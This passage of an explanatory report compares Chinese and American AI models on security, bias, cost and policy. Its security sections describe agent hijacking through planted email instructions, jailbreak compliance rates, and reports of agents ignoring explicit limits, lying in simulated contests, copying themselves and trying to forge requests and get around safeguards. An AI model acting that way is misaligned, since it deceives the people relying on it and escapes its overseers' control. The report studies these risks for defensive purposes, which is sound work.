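| User data goes to China | Nothing | Nearly everything, through the choice of server |
| Outsiders misdirect an AI agent | How well the model resists hidden instructions | The agent's access to data and tools, and added filters |
| The model helps malicious users | How readily it refuses | Filters and monitoring, but only for the host's own customers |
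| Answers follow the Chinese government's line | The bias from training | Added censorship in the developer's own service, and further training |

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published the best-known tests on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which included public tests and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

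The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mini achieved results similar to DeepSeek's for 35% less on average. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that this calculation included retries and calls to software tools, which outweighed DeepSeek's lower list price. The cost finding is now out of date, since CAISI found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American competitor on most tests. DeepSeek has also replaced all three models evaluated in 2025, so their security results are mainly of historical interest.

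The US government had an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a good reason to look closely at which models and conditions CAISI compared, but a weaker reason to dismiss the measurements, because CAISI has since published results that do not suit Lutnick's message, including V4 Pro's lower cost and a favourable security result for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

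### Hijacked agents

CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website. For example, an assistant that handles a customer's inbox might open a message with instructions to send the customer's passwords to a stranger. The attacker needs no connection to the model's developer. Hosting the model on an American server does not solve this problem, because a hijacked agent can leak data from there too.

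In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in a simulated environment.

A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%. A startup might manage a 12% hijacking rate with some human supervision, but could hardly use an agent that attackers hijack 60% of the time. In either case, the tests showed a weakness but provided no evidence that DeepSeek had created it on purpose. A developer that had spent little effort training its models to resist hijacking would get the same result.

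GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI placed the model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and started from 31 publicly available attacks. The tests covered four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination, CAISI used a trial set to find the attack that worked best against each model, then measured that attack's success in new scenarios. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

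CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs, so its evidence is narrower. Together, the results suggest that poor resistance to hijacking is a fault of particular models, not of Chinese models in general.

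American models need the same scrutiny. CAISI ran early hijacking experiments on agents powered by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which other researchers had found to be among the most resistant models. Whichever model a startup chooses, it can also limit the damage from a hijacking by restricting the agent's permissions. An agent that isn't allowed to send email, for example, can't send phishing emails. TechInformed describes guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that recommends giving agents as little access as possible, using temporary credentials, and deciding in advance who monitors an agent and who can stop it.

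### Requests for harmful help

Developers train most models to refuse openly harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get past that training. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests in the 2025 evaluation, while the American models answered 8%.

The American models also answered some malicious requests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested over two years, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. All the developers therefore share this problem, but a model that answers 94% of malicious requests offers almost no resistance to a casual user who copies a jailbreak from the internet.

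Here too, GLM-5.2 improved on DeepSeek's older models. CAISI wrote 30 requests about cyberattacks with clearly malicious or unauthorised purposes, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without stating a malicious purpose, and the model never refused. Security researchers do the same work legitimately, so a developer might reasonably allow some of it. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail but did not check accuracy, so the result does not show how useful the answers would be to someone planning harm.

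CAISI tested the American models with all the filters that their developers include in the public versions, while it tested the Chinese models without added filters, as a company would run them if it only downloaded the weights. This fairly compares what customers get by default, but some of the difference comes from filters that an American host could add to a Chinese model. CAISI did not test how much such filters would help.

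A company that runs the model itself is also responsible for access controls, logging and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Filters at a startup or host cannot stop a malicious user who runs a private copy, and people can remove the safeguards trained into published weights. The refusal rate therefore helps predict how a startup's product will respond to its users, but the model's abilities matter more for judging what a determined attacker could do with the weights.

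### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as attackers

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, AISI and CAISI tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks and published the results on July 23 as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets partial credit for each stage it completes. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which the agencies estimate would take a human expert around 20 hours. The table also draws on The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

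| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the most capable |

Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model on these tests but well behind the best American models. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access.

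Ten attempts, with one success, are too few to estimate how often Kimi K3 could complete the attack. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of no more than one. The simulation was also easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and the designers had built in a route for the attacker. TechInformed notes that later steps are longer and need more specialised knowledge, so the average of 17 steps does not mean that Kimi K3 did half the work.

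Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. To measure the American models' full abilities, the agencies had switched off their outer filters, which are on in the public versions. The table therefore compares the models' abilities, not how much help an ordinary customer could get from each. Someone seeking help with an attack might get more from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that blocks the request.

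By Z.ai's own figures, its GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 within a month. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on August 14 and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Both versions use the same base model, and Xataka's *Z.ai entrenó GLM-5.3 para programar mejor* reports that Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to post-training. Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find software flaws, but said it had not expected the model's ability to exploit them to grow so quickly. A security test of one version can therefore be a poor guide to the next, even when both use the same base model.

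Outside tests found that GLM-5.3 could carry out cyberattacks, but their results differed on how close it was to the best American models. Anthropic said in September that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own restricted Mythos model, and that relatively simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, it refused none and completed three at least once, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and somewhat different assessment. These results are compatible if GLM-5.3 is good at attacking individual flaws but worse at linking many steps together. Irregular's test is more independent, because Anthropic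 competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting access to models like Mythos.

AISI warns that the growing abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Defenders can also use these models. In July 2026, after an agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face investigated using GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A model that readily handles attack code is useful in an investigation, and running it in-house keeps evidence of the intrusion private.

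### Political bias

CAISI's 2025 report found that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1's answers matched misleading party positions 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. In English, which most American startups use, V3.1's rate was roughly double that of the American models.

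CAISI found a wider difference between languages when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. On average, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, roughly as many as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek report, so the scores from the two evaluations can't be compared directly.

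NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported much higher rates in July 2025. It asked five Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, about ten false claims from media linked to the Chinese state. The models repeated or failed to correct the claims 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*.

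NewsGuard's choice of questions and scoring method probably explain much of the difference between its results and CAISI's. It chose claims that state-affiliated media were already promoting, on subjects such as Taiwan and the South China Sea, and counted evasive answers as failures. It tested ten Western models on only two of the ten claims. Almost all rejected them, though Meta's Llama failed once. The audit is good evidence that the Chinese models are unreliable on these subjects, but it included too few questions for a precise comparison.

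How much a model's censorship matters depends on the product. Taiwan will seldom come up in a tool that sorts invoices, but users may ask a general assistant about it soon after launch. When Boox, which makes e-book readers, switched its assistant to a Chinese model, users found that the assistant blocked the phrase "Winnie the Pooh" and denied the Uyghur genocide. After public complaints, Boox went back to an assistant based on OpenAI's technology.

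### Insecure code and political triggers

Political training might also affect a model's nonpolitical work. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether DeepSeek R1 writes less secure software when a prompt mentions a subject sensitive to the Chinese government. The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the results.

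The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution, a company based in Taiwan, or no description. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. They sent each combination to the model five times, for 30,250 prompts in total. A second language model then graded the security of the code. A human checked 85 of its grades and found that it had identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

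When the prompt didn't describe what the code was for, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. Lawfare gives the figure for a Western open model as 16%, so R1 was only slightly worse on these prompts. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. Mentions of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code.

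The size of the effect is less certain than CrowdStrike's headline suggests. Each description produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result reflects about 20 extra insecure answers. With 121 descriptions, around six would appear statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and CrowdStrike does not report correcting for this. The Tibet example also mentioned an industrial control system, and the model might write worse code for any such system. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single percentage, because an effect on several subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

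CrowdStrike found largely the same pattern, often stronger, in the version of Llama that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. A startup that chooses a model based on Llama may therefore still inherit biases from R1 if someone trained the model on R1's answers. The same researchers ran both tests, so the second is not an independent replication.

In a second experiment, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but the site did not check who was using it, so anyone could open the panel. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. A similar site for a football fan club also had flaws, but less serious ones. CrowdStrike does not say how many times it repeated the experiment, so the 35% is hard to interpret.

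None of this demonstrates sabotage. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, which then affected its code. A saboteur would presumably want a more reliable weakness than an eight-percentage-point increase in ordinary mistakes.

The evidence of intent is stronger for the model's political refusals. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In its visible reasoning, R1 sometimes described the group as sensitive and planned the whole program, then refused in one line. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek had a legal reason to train its models to avoid certain subjects. That explains the refusals without assuming any plan to harm foreign customers.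 Insecure software is the same problem for a company whatever the cause, and CrowdStrike advises testing a coding model in the setting where programmers will use it.

### What outsiders can learn from the weights

CrowdStrike could attribute the refusals to the model itself only because DeepSeek had published the weights. With a closed model, outsiders often can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. Published weights also stay the same, so other researchers can repeat a test on the same model, while the developer of a closed model may change it between tests.

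Irregular used the published version of GLM-5.3 to examine how it reached its answers as well as how often it was right. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to find flaws deliberately added to open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, memorised code contributed to the answer, though sometimes only by supporting a conclusion the model had already reached. A model that remembers the original program can spot the change without being good at finding flaws, so the test may overstate its ability.

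That test did not prohibit using memorised code. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from reproducing code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so anyway. Its answers were correct, so a score based only on correctness would have counted them as successes. For a startup, this means an agent may complete a task while ignoring the limits placed on it. Because the weights are public, anyone can check the GLM-5.3 results without Z.ai's permission, although public weights were not essential to discovering the behaviour, since Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memorised code.

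Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models behaved deceptively, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. In one simulated contest for business contracts, Qwen3-Max-Preview and Kimi K2 made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and DeepSeek V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. American models produced similar results, and agents built on them also break rules and hide failures. Many of the studies were designed to provoke such behaviour, so these rates don't predict how often it would happen in a startup's product.

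Even when a model's weights are open, outsiders also depend on the developer to learn what happened during training. In September 2026 DeepSeek disclosed that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards, and said it had tightened access controls in response. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Reuters that other incidents in China might not become public.

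## July to December 2026: how American labs and investors responded

In the second half of 2026, American laboratories cut prices for cheap, high-volume work, where they had lost the most ground. The first was OpenAI, which had launched GPT-5.6 in three sizes, charging $30 per million output tokens for Sol, the strongest, $15 for Terra and $6 for Luna (Willison, 2026). On July 30 it cut Terra to $12 and Luna to $1.20, and left Sol at $30. Input prices changed in the same proportions. The cuts came three weeks after launch, though price cuts often take months, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

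OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the price cuts to greater efficiency. Better kernels, the low-level programs that run on its chips, helped lower the cost of serving the model by 20%, and experiments on token generation raised its efficiency by more than 15%. If both gains apply to Luna and combine, a token costs about 30% less to produce. That saving would cover Terra's 20% price cut but not Luna's 80% cut. Either OpenAI had made much larger savings that it did not quantify, or it gave up much of its margin. With a 30% saving, Luna could break even at $1.20 only if its launch price had been about three and a half times its cost at the time.

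Anthropic followed by announcing Claude Haiku 5.5 on October 7, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Its Fastest Model, At 75% Lower Cost* (2026). Output tokens cost $0.50 per million for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, a tenth of Haiku 4.5's price, and $2.50 per million for longer prompts, half the old price.

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* reports that Anthropic estimates the average saving at 75%. About 90% of requests to Haiku 4.5 were under the limit, but the average implies that the few longer requests made up roughly a third of the cost. A startup whose coding agent rereads a lot of code at every step might therefore save closer to half. Anthropic also halved the price of rereading stored text with its mid-sized model, Sonnet 5.5, which it says lowers the cost of most agent work by about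 20%.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | In effect since (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.50 | October 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.66, or $1.32 at peak hours | August 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | July 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.98, or $3.96 at peak hours | August 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $12 | July 30 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | launch |

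These prices show how quickly the gap closed between the cheapest models, though they are not year-end prices, since by October OpenAI and DeepSeek both had newer small models, GPT-6 Luna and V4.1 Flash. At launch, the earlier Luna's output tokens cost 21 times as much as V4 Flash's, which were then $0.28. OpenAI's price cut reduced that to about four times, and DeepSeek's price increase in August reduced it to less than twice. For short prompts, Haiku 5.5 then cost less than V4 Flash at any hour.

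The price gap between a small Chinese model and the best American one is still wide. Sol costs 45 times as much as V4 Flash does outside peak hours. But the strongest Chinese models are no longer especially cheap. Kimi K3 costs half as much as Sol and more than Terra. It also uses many more tokens per request than Moonshot's older models, so the saving over Sol on a finished task could be smaller than the difference in list prices.

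### What drove the cuts

Axios says cheap Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* describes Chinese competition as a likely factor in OpenAI's price cut, but also points to Microsoft, which was openly promoting its own MAI models as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's.

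OpenAI did not mention Chinese models in its announcement. It compared GPT-6 Luna with Anthropic's Fable 5, claiming that Luna does better on a test of professional work at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower. Anthropic in turn reported that Haiku 5.5 scored 72.4% on a test of operating a computer, against 48.9% for Luna. These comparisons are weak evidence of which competitors worried the two companies, because a company selling to American businesses may prefer not to advertise that DeepSeek is an alternative.

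OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model by 80% and its middle model by 20% on the same day, but did not cut the price of Sol, its strongest model. It also introduced a faster mode for Sol at twice the price. If efficiency alone had set the prices, Sol should have become cheaper too. OpenAI seems to have cut prices most where customers had the most alternatives. Those alternatives included small models from American companies, so the pattern is evidence of competition among cheaper models, but not specifically of Chinese competition.

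The timing of Anthropic's cut also leaves unclear whether it was a response to Chinese or American competition. The cut came seven weeks after DeepSeek had more than doubled its prices, which should have eased the pressure from DeepSeek. But Haiku 4.5 was still more than seven times as expensive as V4 Flash outside peak hours, and about four times as expensive as GPT-5.6 Luna, so Anthropic had reason to respond to either. Chinese models probably led American labs to cut prices earlier and more deeply than they otherwise would have. The labs would have had reasons to cut prices anyway, because they were also competing with each other for the same routine work.

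### American open-weight models

Some American companies tried to compete by publishing their own weights. Thinking Machines Lab released its first model in July, the same week that Moonshot made Kimi K3 available. The lab's customisation tool had offered eight versions of Qwen the year before. Its new model has open weights and is built for customers to adapt, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Nvidia was expanding its Nemotron family, whose Nemotron 3 Super had already been one of the more popular American open models for its size. SpaceXAI published Grok Build, which is the software behind its coding agent, not a model.

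Smaller developers had trouble raising money. Arcee AI makes a downloadable model as an alternative to the Chinese ones, and its chief executive, Mark McQuade, told The Wall Street Journal that "every tier-one VC pretty much said no", according to PYMNTS' *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026). Arcee, Reflection AI and Poolside are betting that customers want models as efficient as China's without the geopolitical complications. Jason Warner, Poolside's co-chief executive, said there was a "vast, vast degree of want" for an American company that makes the most capable open model.

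Warner has a product to sell, and customers may want such a model but not be willing to pay extra for it. An American host running Qwen already satisfies customers who only worry about where the servers are. A startup that trains an American model from scratch has to find customers who also care where the weights came from, such as government suppliers.

The economics of open weights give investors another reason to hesitate. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition among hosts pushes the price of using a published model towards the cost of running it. The think tank presents this as an advantage, which it is for customers, but it also means that rivals who paid nothing to train the model can match the developer's price.

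If a startup spent $20 million training a model and competition from other hosts kept its margin to 5 cents per million tokens, it would have to sell 400 trillion tokens to recover the money. That is almost twice what OpenRouter processed in a week in November 2026. Few startups could sell that much before a better free model replaced theirs.

Companies with another source of income can accept such margins. Nvidia is betting that customisable models will increase demand for its chips and software, and Thinking Machines can charge customers for help adapting a model. Moonshot has dealt with the problem through its licence, which requires large hosts of Kimi K3 to negotiate with the company.

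Hosts can also profit from models they did not train. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) cites Cynthia Zhang, founding partner of the Hong Kong venture capital firm FutureX Capital, as saying that Fireworks AI, the American host that helped Harvey train Tenet, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. Some of that revenue may come from non-Chinese models. But an investor who expects open models to spread can back a host, which earns money whichever of them customers choose. Some of the commercial benefit of Chinese models therefore goes to American companies, though not to the ones that train models.

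The Manhattan Institute blames the weak American position largely on irregular releases. American companies release open models voluntarily and as one-offs, so startups cannot plan around the next one. The leading labs don't release even their older models, partly because they fear competitors will train on them.

As a remedy, it proposes attaching a condition to the antitrust safe harbor that the laboratories have requested from Congress. The safe harbor would legally protect them from claims of collusion when they cooperate on security. In return, any laboratory that used it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

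The think tank admits that few models would be suitable. A model would have to be better than Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and not so valuable that releasing it would damage the laboratory's own business. The first two conditions increasingly conflict, because the abilities that make a model good at programming also help it find and exploit software flaws.

The plan might also hurt American startups that already make open models. Arcee, for example, would compete with free models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as those from Alibaba and DeepSeek. American companies that use AI could still benefit from better free models, but the plan would not make investors keener to fund Arcee.

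### The July letter and the Open-Source AI Leadership Act

In July 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted on X an open letter in which two dozen companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, urged lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. In September the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, joined the Open Forum for AI in backing calls for more American open models in its *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026).

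Several signatories have a commercial interest in the question. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft's cloud service offers Chinese models alongside American ones. The quoted sentence is also about open models in general. A rule that stopped American hosts from offering Qwen or DeepSeek would restrict open models too, and those companies would lose business.

The main bill in Congress does more to support American open models than to restrict Chinese ones. Gabe Evans, a Republican representative from Colorado, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, on August 27, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps businesses from adopting American open models, work with companies and startups to remove those barriers, and develop policies that help the models compete.

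The department would also have to assess models from "foreign adversaries" for risks to Americans' data and supply-chain security. It would examine the models' accuracy, censorship, safeguards against misuse and dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical or biological weapons. It would publish its findings and a comparison of the models' adoption, cost and performance with those of American open models. *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), from Evans' office, mentions neither a ban on Chinese models nor money for American ones.

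The adoption figures could be the most useful part, because no existing source covers the whole market. The Commerce Department could ask cloud companies how much their customers use Chinese models, although Evans's summary does not say whether it could require them to answer.

The state-run Global Times says the bill applies a double standard by promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The complaint has some merit because, as Evans describes the bill, it would compare foreign and American models on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance, but assess the risks of only the foreign ones. A startup choosing between GLM-5.2 and an American open model would want to know how easily attackers can hijack each, and testing only the Chinese one would not show which is safer.

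The bill would also need a clear rule for models adapted from other models. It defines a qualified model as one that "U.S. persons" developed and made available, and excludes models from covered nations and entities they control. Harvey's Tenet, for example, is an American adaptation of Kimi K3. If Harvey published the weights, the department would have to decide whether Tenet was American or Chinese. Treating it as American could encourage companies to rename Chinese weights, but treating it as Chinese would disregard Harvey's own training.

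The bill's last reported step was passage by a House subcommittee. House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) lists it for September 1, five days after its introduction, and the subcommittee passed it that day. Global Times reported that "the US Congress" had advanced it, but the full committee, the House and the Senate would still have to act.

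Other AI bills have also moved slowly. Eleven cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Their sponsor hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

Evans's bill lapses if it does not become law before the current Congress ends, and the next one convenes on January 3, 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Democrats will then control both chambers. Nvidia's influence may also have weakened since Huang posted the letter. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the main AI dispute in Congress is over Nvidia's chip sales to China, on which Huang was due to testify in early December.

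### Revenue for frontier research

Critics worry that the shift to cheap models will take away the money that funds the best ones. One AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of businesses' queries, and that the other 5% might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies are preparing to go public, and Axios argues that their valuations depend on frontier AI remaining scarce and lucrative. The Decoder adds that a price war could slow the growth of labs that have committed to enormous spending on infrastructure.

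The usual reply is that the strongest models still bring in most of the revenue. American laboratories still received most of the spending on Vercel's gateway in July, and their revenue there was growing. Even the investor's prediction is compatible with this. If 95 of every 100 equally long answers came from V4 Flash at $0.66 per million tokens and five from Sol at $30, Sol would still account for about 70% of spending on output.

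But share of spending doesn't show lost revenue here either. If Sol had written all 100 answers, its revenue would have been 20 times as high. The reply therefore holds only if demand for difficult work grows quickly, or if most of the cheap work is new and would never have gone to Sol. The labs' income growth so far suggests at least one of these is happening.

Spending shares also don't reflect the full effect of the price cuts. A customer who kept using Luna for the same work after July 30 paid OpenAI a fifth as much. OpenAI needed five times the volume to earn the same revenue from Luna, and more than that to earn the same profit. If Luna cost $0.60 per million output tokens to run, for example, the margin fell from $5.40 to $0.60, and OpenAI would need nine times the volume to earn the same profit. Chinese competition could therefore reduce American laboratories' income considerably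 with little change in their market share.

How much this matters for research depends on where the laboratories make their profits, which cannot be determined from list prices. OpenAI kept Sol's price unchanged, which suggests that customers for the hardest work were not leaving over cost. Zhang estimates that a leading American model earns high profits for only about six months before prices begin to fall. She expects closed models' revenue to decline, but thinks Chinese developers are unlikely to match OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue soon.

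Six months is close to most estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. The two may be connected, because a laboratory can charge a premium only until someone sells a cheaper equivalent. If so, cheap models mainly shorten the time in which a laboratory can earn income from frontier research, rather than eliminate that income. They also give the laboratory a strong reason to release its next model quickly.

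### Whether American laboratories can slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for "pacing", or limiting the speed at which companies develop the most capable AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants democracies to keep that lead "as large as possible".

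Under Amodei's condition, a six-month lead would allow a three-month delay but not a nine-month one. Most estimates put the capability gap at four to eight months, so the condition leaves room for a modest slowdown. The claim that Chinese models' popularity leaves no room is a different argument, because it depends on usage being a sign of capability.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, criticises that confusion in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, but the belief that China is catching up or winning has persisted. Qian attributes this to a "but China" bundle, in which people add other Chinese strengths to the comparison. These include inputs, such as talent, electricity and data, and results, such as commercial success and the use of open-weight models.

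Qian argues that the inputs matter less than people suppose:

- Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that Chinese laboratories lack.
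- Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so laboratories in both countries begin training on largely the same material.

Some of this evidence is less reassuring than Qian suggests. Qian counts it as a Chinese weakness that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. But DeepSeek came within about eight months of the frontier with that staff, so headcount may be a poor guide to a laboratory's ability. The average may also understate the importance of the 13 researchers who left, if they went on to lead laboratories.

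The distinction between use and capability is better supported. When an American host runs DeepSeek's published weights, DeepSeek may receive no money and see no prompts, so this use does little to help it train a better model. Buying directly from DeepSeek does give it money and feedback, but Qian identifies chips as the main constraint, and DeepSeek seems to have raised its prices because it was short of computing power. More American customers might even slow its research in the short run, because serving them would take up machines that the research also needs.

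A model's results on general benchmarks do not establish how capable it is at cyberattacks. Axios noted that in May Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Axios took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. A week later, however, the British and American testing agencies found K3 far behind the best American models on those cyber skills.

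That does not make the American lead safe. Z.ai reported much better results for GLM-5.3 in August, and Britain's AI Security Institute had found the gap in cybersecurity narrowing. Both are good reasons to worry about how much of the lead a slowdown could use up. But they come from tests of what the models can do, so they would be equally strong if no American startup used a Chinese model.

Qian's most useful question is how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down. People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls on chips and on copying American models would put the country further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing, but none of them could say how far ahead it needed to be. If the required lead keeps growing, no lead will justify slowing down. Someone who supports pacing in principle should be able to say in advance how many months of lead would be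 enough and which tests would measure it.

Qian does not offer a number either, and the right one depends partly on how Chinese developers would react. Amodei's condition assumes that they would keep the same pace. If they progress partly by learning from American models, slower American progress would slow them too, and the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay.

The pressure on an American laboratory not to delay a model may come more directly from American rivals than from Chinese ones. If a leading model earns high profits for only six months, a company that holds one back for three could lose half of that period to a competitor. Customers with the hardest and best-paid work would most likely go to another American laboratory, since no Chinese model can yet replace a leading American one as well.

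## February to December 2026: distillation disputes and export controls

American export controls restrict what leaves the United States and, in some cases, what foreign factories make with American technology, but they don't restrict what comes in. A startup that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on an American server exports nothing, so the government can't use chip controls to stop it. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights, but only those of certain closed models, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. BIS removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

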